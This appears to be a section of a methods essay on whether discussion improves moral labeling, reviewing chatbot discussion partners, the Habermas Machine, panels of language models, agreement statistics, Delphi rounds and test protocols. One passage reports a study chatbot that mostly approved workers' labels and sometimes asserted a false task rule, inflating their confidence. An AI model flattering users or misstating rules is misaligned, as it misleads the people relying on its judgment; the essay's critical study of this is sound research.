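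A project could hold a deliberative poll on a few general questions that come up in many posts, such as whether relatives must respect a dead person's wishes about money. Raters would then label the individual posts alone. A weekend of discussion could inform hundreds of labels, and raters would not learn how others judged a particular post. But a mistaken conclusion about inheritance would affect every post about a will, and labeling more such posts would not correct it. Raters who attended the whole weekend could also still miss important details when reading a post.

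## Language models as discussion partners and as panels

A chatbot could give raters some of the benefits of discussion without letting them influence one another. A rater would label a post alone, talk it over with a language model and then label it again. Omar could correct his mistake if asked whose money had paid for the flat. Lena could defend her view without delaying four other people, and she would not learn that she was outnumbered.

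However, a model that talks to every rater is a common cause of their errors. Suppose 25 independent raters would each be right 70% of the time alone. Talking to the model raises their accuracy to 90% on four posts out of five, but on the fifth the model suggests a plausible misreading and their accuracy falls to 40%. Each rater is now right 80% of the time on average, but the majority of the 25 is right on only 83% of posts, down from 98%. With only five raters, the majority's accuracy would rise slightly, from 84% to 86%. Even though the raters never talk to each other, the correlation between whether any two of them are right is now 0.25.

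### A chatbot that asks questions

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tried this approach on the sarcasm and relation tasks from Schaekermann's experiment. They had 133 American crowdworkers each label one product review and one sentence, discuss both labels with Claude 3 Haiku (a small model from 2024), and then label the texts again. They instructed the model to question the worker's reasoning in the manner of Socrates, stay neutral and use no outside knowledge.

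Twenty-one of the relation sentences had an official answer. After the conversations, 64.79% of the labels on these sentences were correct, compared with 48.86% in Schaekermann's data, where people had discussed the texts with each other. On the sarcasm task, which has no official answers, workers changed 6.15% of their labels, compared with 11.44% in Schaekermann's data, but the difference was not significant.

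The accuracy comparison is weak because Khadar and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to discuss the texts with other people. The earlier data came from different workers on a different platform, years before. Those workers never discussed some of the labels, because Schaekermann's software started a discussion only when workers disagreed.

The two sets of labels also had different mixes of sentences. The official answer was "not expressed" for 63% of the new labels and 74% of the old ones. Workers in both studies tended to see relations that the sentences did not express, so the older mix was harder for them. The last row of the table adjusts the older data to the newer mix.

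| Relation labels | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Khadar, with a chatbot | 53.5% | 64.8% |
| Schaekermann's data | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| Schaekermann's data, adjusted | 53.5% | 55.4% |

After this adjustment, both groups start at the same accuracy, and the chatbot's advantage shrinks from 16 percentage points to about nine. The improvement with the chatbot is also based on only 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the conversation and 46 after. No comparison group reconsidered its labels without discussion, so some of the gain could have come from reconsidering alone.

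The experiment also produced an example of a shared error. Khadar and colleagues found that the model sometimes told workers that a sentence had to state a relation explicitly, although the task also allowed implied relations. Some workers changed their labels as a result. Of the 31 relation labels that switched, 24 went from "expressed" to "not expressed", the change this false rule would encourage. The rule could have raised the accuracy score, because a worker who always answered "not expressed" would have been right 63% of the time.

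The conversations probably did help workers judge the sentences, though 71 labels are too few to estimate by how much. The number of incorrect "expressed" labels fell from 25 to 16. If the model had pushed all workers equally towards "not expressed", six or seven of the 18 correct "expressed" labels should have disappeared too, but the net loss was one. Khadar and colleagues also report that the model corrected misunderstandings of the task more often than it caused them.

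Workers' confidence rose much more than their accuracy. Across both tasks, they were very sure of 57.5% of their labels before the conversation and 85.3% after it. The model's most common type of message approved the worker's label, which may explain part of the increase. One worker felt the model was "an echo chamber", while another found it so insistent that it seemed unable to accept his inference. A project that gives more weight to confident labels should therefore use the confidence ratings from before the conversation.

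Replacing human partners with a chatbot reduced waiting time more than working time. Workers who used the chatbot spent an average of 15.4 minutes labeling and discussing two texts, or nearly eight minutes per text. Schaekermann's workers took up to four hours for ten texts, but they spent most of that time waiting between four stages of about 15 minutes each.

Sending raters to the chatbot only when their labels are unusual would save money, but Khadar and colleagues warn that it would slow down the people whose perspectives a perspectivist dataset most needs and expose them to a model that may favor majority views. They suggest giving every rater the same chance of a conversation, or paying for the extra time.

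### Chatbots and political opinions

Larger experiments have tested whether a chatbot that asks questions changes political opinions. *Beyond argumentation*, an October 2025 working paper by José Ramón Enríquez, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total.

The first experiment was about gun rules for people with mental illnesses. Some participants talked to a chatbot that prompted them to spell out the arguments for their position. Others wrote a reflective paragraph, talked to a chatbot about their emotions or had a chatbot correct their grammar. Compared with the other groups, people with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after talking to the chatbot that asked for their arguments.

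The second experiment compared the questioning chatbot with grammar correction on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, and they donated more across party lines. The effect was largest on abortion, where the two parties had agreed most at the start. Participants' views on issues they had not discussed hardly changed. After a month, the effects had partly faded.

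In this study, people who listed arguments for their own side became more moderate, whereas Mercier and Sperber's theory would predict that they become surer. They also moderated more than people who wrote reflections on their own, which suggests that being questioned makes a difference. Enríquez analyzed the transcripts and found that participants considered other perspectives more, but their arguments did not improve.

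*Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) appears to describe the plan for these experiments. The plan's date in the public registry is 26 February 2025, almost three weeks after the listed start of the first intervention. Unless the researchers also filed it elsewhere before they began, it gives less protection against choosing analyses after seeing the data. One of the plan's main outcomes is movement from an extreme stance towards the middle. This is reasonable for a study of polarization, but it is a poor measure of whether moral labels are better, because a rater who moves towards the middle of the scale becomes less accurate if the act really is very wrong.

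A chatbot can also raise objections instead of asking questions, and the choice may matter. Zhu and Naqvi (2026), in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, conclude that the social benefits of arguing about politics with an AI's help depend on how the dialogue is designed.

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) also found that AI reduced polarization in two preregistered experiments with representative American samples. A labeling project should be wary of making reduced polarization its goal. If researchers told a chatbot to moderate opinions and then reported moderate labels, they would be measuring the effect of their own prompt.

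### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Researchers who want people's considered opinions can test whether a chatbot changes minds in the same way as a good discussion. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared the effects of six models on people's opinions, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with the results of four earlier deliberative polls. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a set of policy proposals from those polls or, as a control, travel. The policy conversations averaged about ten minutes.

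Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations, and Hewitt and colleagues found no such relationship in the control group. This is encouraging because the models were not instructed to imitate a deliberative poll. But people may have changed their minds for different reasons in the polls and in the chatbot conversations. Half of the 12 topics also concerned how chatbots should behave, and a model's responses may be slanted on that subject.

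On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 in the original polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the chatbots may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank in the polls but not after the conversations, perhaps partly because people who talk to a chatbot don't meet anyone from the other party.

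A shared bias can move the average label without changing the spread, so a stable or growing spread does not rule one out. To detect such a bias, a project could randomly assign raters to different models and compare the average labels. The comparison would not reveal a bias common to all the models.

### The Habermas Machine

Language models can also pass arguments between people who never speak to each other. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in October 2024, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They tested it with 5,734 participants in small groups. The procedure works as follows:

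1. Each member of a group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system then simulates an election with these predicted rankings and shows the group a winning statement.
4. Members write criticisms of the statement, and the system uses them to draft and select a revised version.

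*AI Mediation for Deliberation*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that the system drafts a statement in seconds, whereas human mediators needed several minutes. Participants also preferred the system's statements to the human mediators'. Tessler and colleagues found that group members' positions moved closer together after the procedure, but not when members exchanged opinions without a mediator. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population, though the same team ran that test.

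This convergence is weak evidence of accuracy, because the system selects the statements it predicts members will support. It also does not check facts, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. If Omar wrote that the sister had only refused to spend her own salary, his mistake could end up in a draft, and another member would have to notice it.

A statement that everyone supports may also leave the label undecided. Ruth and Lena could agree that someone who keeps money meant for a brother's studies should at least tell him, but they would still disagree about whether the sister was wrong to keep it. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, so a project could learn more from the statement than from a unanimous group label. The project should still collect each member's verdict privately afterwards.

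### Groups of language models

Some researchers have replaced all the human participants with language models. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Each model first worked alone, rating how acceptable harmful acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment. At the end, each copy wrote a private reflection and gave a final rating.

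Groups of models gave more utilitarian ratings than models working alone, matching Keshmirian's finding for human groups and individuals. The shift came from "personal" dilemmas, in which someone harms another person directly, for example by pushing him off a bridge. Being in a group raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80% in these dilemmas. Ratings did not change significantly for dilemmas involving indirect harm, such as harm caused by pulling a lever. The shift was largest for Gemma 3, while GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in groups of three.

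The solo models had no equivalent of the six rounds of discussion, so the extra text may have caused part of the shift. Adding an arm in which one model wrote six rounds of reflections alone would show whether the other copies' messages mattered.

Keshmirian and colleagues compared groups of language models with human groups, using the same four types of dilemma as the human research. The human groups had become more sensitive to consequences. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when this produced the best outcome, while QwQ groups favored the better outcome more generally. Llama 3.3 groups shifted most, and on some dilemmas they also became more favorable to choices that the researchers describe as having the worst outcomes. The researchers conclude that the mechanisms behind these shifts differ from those in human groups.

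The evidence for these separate mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the shift. When Keshmirian and colleagues combined all six models, the pattern resembled that of human groups. The results for QwQ and GPT-4.1 were barely significant (p = 0.040 and p = 0.049), and testing six models on four types of dilemma would produce about one such result by chance. The odd Llama finding is also hard to interpret, because the paper elsewhere defines the same type of dilemma as one where acting produces the best outcome and breaks no norm.

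### What a panel of models measures

Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them provides little more information than a single copy. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, three copies would provide as much information as 1.15 independent raters, and 25 copies as much as 1.24. Asking a model the same question many times gives a precise estimate of its usual answer, and high agreement among the copies would mostly show that the model is consistent.

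Discussion among copies of one model adds no new annotators, and on some dilemmas it shifts the answer. A project that used a panel of such copies to label cases of direct harm could record more approval of the harm than the model would give alone. Even if this shift resembles one found in human groups, it doesn't show what people would think after reflection.

Combining different models might help, but only if they make different mistakes. *Can LLMs deliberate?* examined 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, using 11 model configurations and 12 topics from citizens' assemblies. The discussions were about as good as those in human groups (2.94 against 2.98 on the study's measure of quality), but the diversity of perspectives was much lower (6.5 against 18.8). Someone who read the transcripts for civility and well-supported arguments could easily miss this difference. Views also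 moved further apart during the models' discussions, whereas human groups converged. A panel of models is therefore a poor simulation of a human discussion.

That study did not measure whether groups became more utilitarian, so it does not show whether the shift occurs in newer models. Keshmirian and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, and the size of the shift varied enough that one model's result is a poor predictor of another's. Researchers who want to use a current model would have to compare the model's solo and group labels on a sample of their project's posts.

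Models may be more useful for finding considerations than for giving verdicts. For the post about tuition, several models could each list the facts and arguments that bear on the sister's conduct. A researcher could combine the lists, remove errors and check that the result includes both the grandmother's money and Lena's argument that a dead relative's wish binds nobody. Every rater would then read the same list before relabeling alone. The list would still influence all their labels, but the researcher could correct it once instead of reading hundreds of separate conversations.

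## Discussion in moral labeling projects, and protocols that test its effect

Most moral datasets still come from people who label alone. For *Moral Safety in LLMs*, three annotators chose between two courses of action in 100 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers kept the majority's choice. Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.32. Pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 66 dilemmas. Since a unanimous vote produces three agreeing pairs and a split vote produces one, 51 of the 100 labels must have come from a two-to-one vote.

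The annotators then read what each option would lead to and chose again, but 48 votes were still split. Missing information about the outcomes therefore explains few of the splits, though annotators who had just written down one answer may have been slow to change it. If three other people from the same population had labeled the dilemmas, their majority would probably have matched the first majority on 66% to 79% of them, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread. All of this assumes that the labels were independent, but the annotators worked on a shared spreadsheet, so they may have been able to see one another's answers.

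For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, three annotators from a pool of five labeled each of 500 scenarios, also independently, and reached a kappa of 0.755. The researchers had picked short, clear scenarios, which probably explains much of the difference. The annotators agreed far less about reasons. When they chose moral principles to explain why an everyday act was wrong, two annotators shared, on average, only 42% of the principles that either had chosen.

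### Projects that train raters or let them talk

Some projects train annotators before they label texts. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) describes three collections of texts labeled according to moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into five pairs, such as care and harm. Trained annotators labeled 35,000 tweets for one collection and 16,123 Reddit comments for another. For the third, 854 members of the US public took an online training and then highlighted passages in news articles that expressed the one concern they were assigned. Such training teaches people what a category means and need not involve discussing the texts in the dataset.

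In other projects, raters discuss the texts themselves. For *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset for studying the values in language models, five authors labeled 699 prompts and then discussed the 156 on which they disagreed until they had a final set of labels. Some of their differences came from habit. One rater might add a label only if the prompt contained a matching keyword, while another added every label that could be relevant. For *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a dataset about the public "canceling" of people, the discussions took place after the labeling was over, so they could not affect the labels.

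Schmer-Galunder and colleagues hired two groups of four raters to label nearly 12,000 online comments for qualities such as compassion and moral outrage. In three training sessions, the raters labeled examples alone and then discussed their differences. Each group later met with a researcher every week to go over difficult comments. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was on average 0.25 higher than in an earlier crowdsourced project. For moral outrage, it was 0.53, compared with 0.30 in the earlier project.

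Besides discussion, the two projects differed in many ways, including their raters, comments and definitions. Definitions alone may matter a good deal. In pilot studies with ordinary crowdworkers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 before the researchers rewrote the definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 afterward. The raters also had a reason to agree, because the researchers tracked how much each of them contributed to alpha and raised the pay of one group that worked fast and agreed well. None of the raters placed themselves at or to the right of the political center, so the meetings may have resembled the like-minded discussions that produce group polarization.

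For *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) checked the labels in several rounds. Two people independently decided whether each German passage was a moralization, meaning that it appeals to a moral value to support a demand. Their kappa was 0.71, and an expert settled the disagreements. Other raters then marked the values and demands, a second person reviewed each file, and the team discussed the difficult cases. Finally, three experts rechecked passages in the test set that had been labeled neutral and found another 278 moralizations that the original kappa had not revealed.

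Three experts and two student assistants later labeled 150 of these passages using the same detailed instructions. The experts marked 38% as moralizations on average, and the students marked 23% and 24%. In the corpus itself, after all the reviews, 49% of these passages are marked as moralizations. Becker, Sommer and colleagues suggest that the everyday idea of moralizing is narrower than their definition, which people learn to apply by working on the project. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did. They may have become better at recognizing moralizations, or they may have picked up one another's habits, and it is hard to tell which with only five people. The experts have some claim to be right about what counts as a moralization because the project defines the term, but nobody has the same authority over a moral judgment such as whether a sister is at fault.

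### Agreement after discussion

Labels are reliable if other raters who followed the same procedure would give the same ones. Agreement among raters who have just discussed the item with each other doesn't measure this. Before Ruth, Omar, Lena, Piotr and Grace discussed the tuition post, four of the ten pairs among them agreed. After they settled on a group label, all ten did. Any panel that has to reach consensus will show perfect agreement, even if another panel reaches the opposite verdict.

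Some researchers outside moral labeling distinguish agreement between independent labels from agreement reached through discussion or review. For *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a study of language-processing systems, two raters coded 179 systems separately. The researchers computed kappa before the raters resolved their differences, then used the consensus labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on AI security, reports a kappa of 1.00 for some fields but warns that this reflects "consensus text entry rather than an independent reliability estimate". In *MDACE* (2023), a dataset of medical records, agreement was low at first and high after the coders had reviewed each other's work. The project published both figures, so readers can see how much of the final agreement came from the review.

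When raters work separately, their agreement is also evidence about the guidelines. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021) notes that when labels are not fixed in advance, agreement reflects the reliability of the whole labeling scheme. After a discussion, raters may agree because of something they settled in conversation but never wrote down, so the next team will not know about it.

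A project that uses discussion can still measure reliability by comparing separate panels. Suppose two panels each discuss the same 100 posts, and 96% of the private labels match within each panel. If the panels' majorities match on only 70 posts, and each panel finds fault in half of them, the kappa between panels is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. This kappa, rather than the higher agreement within each panel, measures how much the labels depend on who was on the panel.

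Small samples make any such figure uncertain. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals and analyzing where raters disagree. For the two annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* whose kappa was 0.30, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.11 to 0.49. Verbal descriptions don't show this uncertainty. *Moral Safety in LLMs* calls its kappas of 0.32 and 0.36 "moderate", but on a common scale reproduced in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018), anything from 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair".

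### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Whether raters should discuss cases depends on what the project asks them to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches. Descriptive annotation asks raters for their own views, which produces a survey of beliefs. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. According to *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023), someone designing a content moderation system would choose the prescriptive approach, because the system has to enforce one policy.

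A descriptive project would ask Lena whether she thinks the sister is at fault. If Ruth persuades her first, the answer no longer shows what Lena thought on her own. A prescriptive project might tell raters that money left for a purpose belongs to that purpose. Lena could then answer "at fault" even if she thought the rule was wrong. If she gave a different answer, either she misapplied the rule or the rule needs rewriting, and discussion helps with both problems. The Moralization Corpus is prescriptive in this sense, so its reviews and team discussions are easier to defend.

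Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues advise dataset builders to aim for one approach and document it. *Moral Safety in LLMs* mixes the two by asking annotators for their own decisions and then keeping only the majority's, which treats the others as mistakes. A project that collects considered opinions fits neither approach exactly, because it surveys what people believe, as a descriptive project does, but its annotators should hear other people's reasons before they answer.

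### Which disagreements to keep

Perspectivists object to resolving disagreement when raters differ for good reasons. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias", statistical deviation and prejudice. If the average label counts as the truth, anyone far from the average is biased in the statistical sense. But that person may belong to the community a text is about and understand it better than the other raters do, in which case the average reflects prejudice. Discussion can help such a rater by letting them explain what the others have missed, but it can also wear them down until they give in and their dissent goes unrecorded.

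Some disagreement, however, has nothing to do with perspective. Omar, for example, had missed a line. Raters also contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, two raters with the same inclinations would disagree on about a quarter of yes-or-no questions. Pairs of annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* disagreed on about a third of the dilemmas. If they were equally inconsistent, most of that disagreement could have arisen without any difference in values.

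Software can't easily separate mistakes from minority views. Mokhberian and colleagues cite the tweet "no justice, no peace", which some annotators had labeled "degradation" or "non-moral", labels the researchers consider unrelated to the text. In another example, the right label for a tweet celebrating the arrest of police officers depends on whether the annotator supports the police. One of their filters removes a label if texts with similar wording mostly have a different one, so it would remove a careless label and a rare but considered one in the same way. Programs trained on the filtered data predicted majority labels better, but the researchers had filtered the data before setting some aside for testing, which also made the test easier.

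Asking raters for their reasons works better. *From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 101 papers on subjective labeling with the practice of qualitative researchers, who label texts themselves and refine the labels through discussion, and it recommends that raters explain their choices. If Omar had written "she can spend her salary as she likes", a researcher would have seen that he had misread the post. Lena's reason, "a dead relative's wish doesn't bind anyone", would have shown that her label wasn't careless. Fleisig and colleagues also mention control items on which no attentive rater could reasonably disagree. These identify careless raters, but not a careful rater's occasional slip.

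### Delphi rounds

The Delphi method lets people influence one another without meeting. Panelists, usually experts, answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organizers send back a summary of the answers, and everyone answers again. In the version used for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), each panelist saw their own previous answer beside the distribution of everyone's answers, and could add comments. *Take the Power Back* (2026), a study of moderation tools for Instagram, used the method partly because anonymity limits the influence of social dynamics.

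With anonymity, Lena would not have felt that she was holding up the meeting. But the summary also shows how many people gave each reason, and the Reddit experiment showed that anonymous percentages alone change some people's moral verdicts. For moral labels, the organizers could circulate the reasons without the counts.

The rule for ending the rounds matters too. *Towards an Understanding of Developer Experience-Driven Transparency in Software Ecosystems* (2025) stopped once the middle half of the answers spanned no more than one point and the standard deviation was at most 1.5. Eight ratings of 5 and two of 2 would pass, even though a fifth of the panel is on the other side of the scale. Stopping at consensus also guarantees that the final answers agree, whatever made people change them. *Evaluating Quality of Gaming Narratives Co-created with AI* (2025) describes stopping when answers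 barely change between rounds, which allows a panel to finish divided. A labeling project could more simply fix the number of rounds in advance.

### Judgment Sieve

*Judgment Sieve* measures ambiguity and disagreement separately by having each rater give a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single one. Ambiguity is the average width of the ranges. Disagreement is high when the ranges overlap less than ranges of the same width would if placed at random.

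Suppose two raters each give a range of acceptable ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. If they answer 0.2–0.8 and 0.3–0.9, both are unsure, but their ranges overlap heavily. If they answer 0.1–0.2 and 0.6–0.7, both are sure, but they disagree. A plain average would be near the middle of the scale in both cases. Ambiguous cases like the first get added context, such as the comment a reply was answering, while disputed cases like the second go to a new group for discussion and a guideline.

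The researchers tested this by having people rate the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 online comments. In the most ambiguous tenth of cases, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments. In the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% and 11.2%, respectively. Each tenth contains only five cases, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme when measured again. In a simulation, choosing the remedy case by case lowered both kinds of uncertainty among the cases that received a remedy, but the reduction was not significant across all cases.

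Adding context to every case increased disagreement by 2.1% for the word pairs and 3.5% for the comments. People who understand a case better may discover that they disagree about it. The five raters could also disagree more if they all knew exactly what the grandmother had said about the money.

Guidelines can also turn a descriptive moral labeling project into a prescriptive one. Suppose Ruth and Lena agreed on a guideline telling later raters to respect a dead person's stated wishes. Disagreement would fall, but later raters would be applying that rule instead of giving their own views.

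### Keeping every label

A procedure that asks for labels before and after discussion can serve users who want different things, as long as the dataset keeps all of them. A version for moral cases could run as follows:

1. Each rater labels the case alone and records a confidence rating and a reason.
2. The researchers randomly assign raters to discuss the case, to see only a panel's verdicts, or to reconsider it alone for the same length of time.
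3. Panels begin by reading out their written reasons. Half of them, chosen at random, also agree on a group label.
4. All raters label the case again in private, once straight away and once a week later.
5. The dataset includes every label and reason, with the time and the number of the panel.

Researchers can then use the first labels to study present opinion and the later ones to study considered opinion. They can use the panel numbers to estimate how strongly labels correlate within a panel. Asking only half of the panels for a group label shows whether having to agree changes what people say in private.

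### Five tests

These records allow five tests of whether discussion corrected raters or only made them conform. Suppose 60% of raters who started in their panel's minority accept the majority's verdict as the group label, but only 25% still give that verdict in private right afterwards. The other 35% accepted the group label without changing their own judgment. Comparing group and private labels doesn't show why the 25% changed their minds.

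Suppose 12% of minority raters switch after seeing only the others' verdicts, and 5% of comparable raters switch after reconsidering alone. Then 7 of the 25 points can be attributed to learning that others disagreed, and another 13 to the conversation. Conversations include tone of voice and personal charm as well as reasons, so the reasons alone account for at most 13 points.

Having raters label the same case again in private a week later shows whether the change lasted. If the share of raters with a changed label falls from 25% to 8%, many of them may have been responding to the mood of the meeting. They may also have forgotten a good argument, and some people change their moral answers within a week for no clear reason. Researchers should therefore compare these results with those of raters who reconsidered alone.

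Discussion can also affect how raters judge cases they never discussed. Suppose Ruth persuades Grace that money left for someone's studies is not the sister's to spend. Grace should then be more critical of a man who keeps money his uncle left for a cousin's wedding, but no more critical of a man who refuses to pay for the wedding out of his own salary. If she becomes harsher towards both, the discussion has made her stricter in general. If neither verdict changes, she may have conformed, or she may have learned something that applies only to the first post, as Omar did. The test is therefore better at detecting when a rater has learned a new principle than when she has corrected a fact.

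The fifth test compares groups that began with opposite majorities.

### Ten groups, one case

In another invented example, researchers use independent labels to form ten groups of five for the tuition post. Five groups start with three members who chose "at fault" and two who chose "not at fault", and the other five start with the reverse, so every group has someone to speak for each side. The table gives the number of private "at fault" labels.

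| | Groups that began 3–2 for "at fault" | Groups that began 3–2 for "not at fault" |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 15 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| After, if groups follow their majority | 24 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| After, if the same reasons persuade both sets of groups | 22 of 25 | 19 of 25 |

If groups follow their majority, the gap between the two sets grows from 20 percentage points to 88, and the verdict depends almost entirely on who was in the group. If the same reasons persuade people in every group, the gap shrinks to 12 points and both sets end up on the same side. If the raters understood the post from the start and differ in their values, the gap stays near 20 points.

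Judging the procedure by inter-annotator agreement would be misleading here, because it would favor groups that merely exaggerated their starting positions over groups persuaded by reasons. Before the discussion, 40% of the pairs within each group agree. Depending on how the labels fall, agreement could rise to 88% if groups follow their majority, but only to 70% if reasons persuade them.

Chance is unlikely to explain the last row, in which at least three of the five groups that began with "not at fault" must have reversed. If four did, and groups normally reverse at random one time in five, the probability of at least four reversals would be under 1%. Even without discussion, the two sets of groups would drift towards each other when they answered again, because first labels are partly random. The raters who reconsidered alone show how large this drift is. But it should bring both sets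 closer to an even split, not carry both well past it.

Convergence still doesn't show that the verdict is correct. Groups with opposite majorities could be pushed towards the same wrong answer by the wording of the post, a shared culture, or arguments that are easier to make on one side. Mock juries' dollar awards, for example, rose after discussion, perhaps because it was easier to argue for a higher award.

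Researchers can test for some shared biases, though not those that everyone has, by changing one thing at a time. For example, if a sister has written a post about a dispute with her brother, they could rewrite it from his point of view, keeping the facts the same. If groups find the sister at fault only in his version, they are siding with whoever tells the story. Researchers could also repeat the test with raters from another country. To see whether groups correct mistakes in both directions, they could add posts in which an easily missed fact favors the narrator.

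### What a discussion costs

The pay in Schmer-Galunder and colleagues' project gives a rough idea of what discussion costs. Their raters earned at least $15 an hour and had to label at least 30 comments an hour, so a label cost at most about 50 cents at the basic rate. If five raters at that rate discuss one case for five minutes, their time costs $6.25, which would pay for 12 more independent labels. Schaekermann's procedure cost about as much per disputed text as 18 independent labels. Moderators, scheduling and the second round of labels cost extra.

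Extra independent labels are clearly a better use of the budget than discussion for measuring present opinion, because discussion would change that opinion. When opinion is close to evenly split, going from five raters to 17 reduces the standard error from 22 percentage points to 12.

If there is a correct answer, the choice between discussion and more independent labels depends on how often most readers get a case wrong. In the earlier example, where one post in six misleads most raters, increasing the number of labels from five to 17 raises the majority's accuracy from 79% to 83%. To match that, discussion among five raters would have to raise the share of misleading posts that the majority gets right from 6% to about 28%, without lowering accuracy on the other posts. This seems achievable if a lone correct reader can prove the point by quoting the post.

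In this example, discussing only the cases where the first five labels differ would cut the cost by a third. It would lose nothing, because a unanimously wrong panel has no member who could correct the others.

Discussing definitions is much cheaper than discussing cases, because one conversation affects every later label. Schmer-Galunder's eight raters each spent seven hours in training, including 2.5 hours of practice on their own. At $15 an hour, that comes to $840, or seven cents per comment in the dataset. If the weekly meetings lasted an hour, ten weeks of them would have added another ten cents per comment. But a bad definition can do more damage than a bad discussion of one post, because it also affects every later label.

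A project can test discussion on a few cases before deciding whether to pay for thousands of discussions. At the same rates, running the ten-group test on 20 cases would cost about $1,250 in discussion time and would show whether panels were correcting mistakes or enlarging their first majority.
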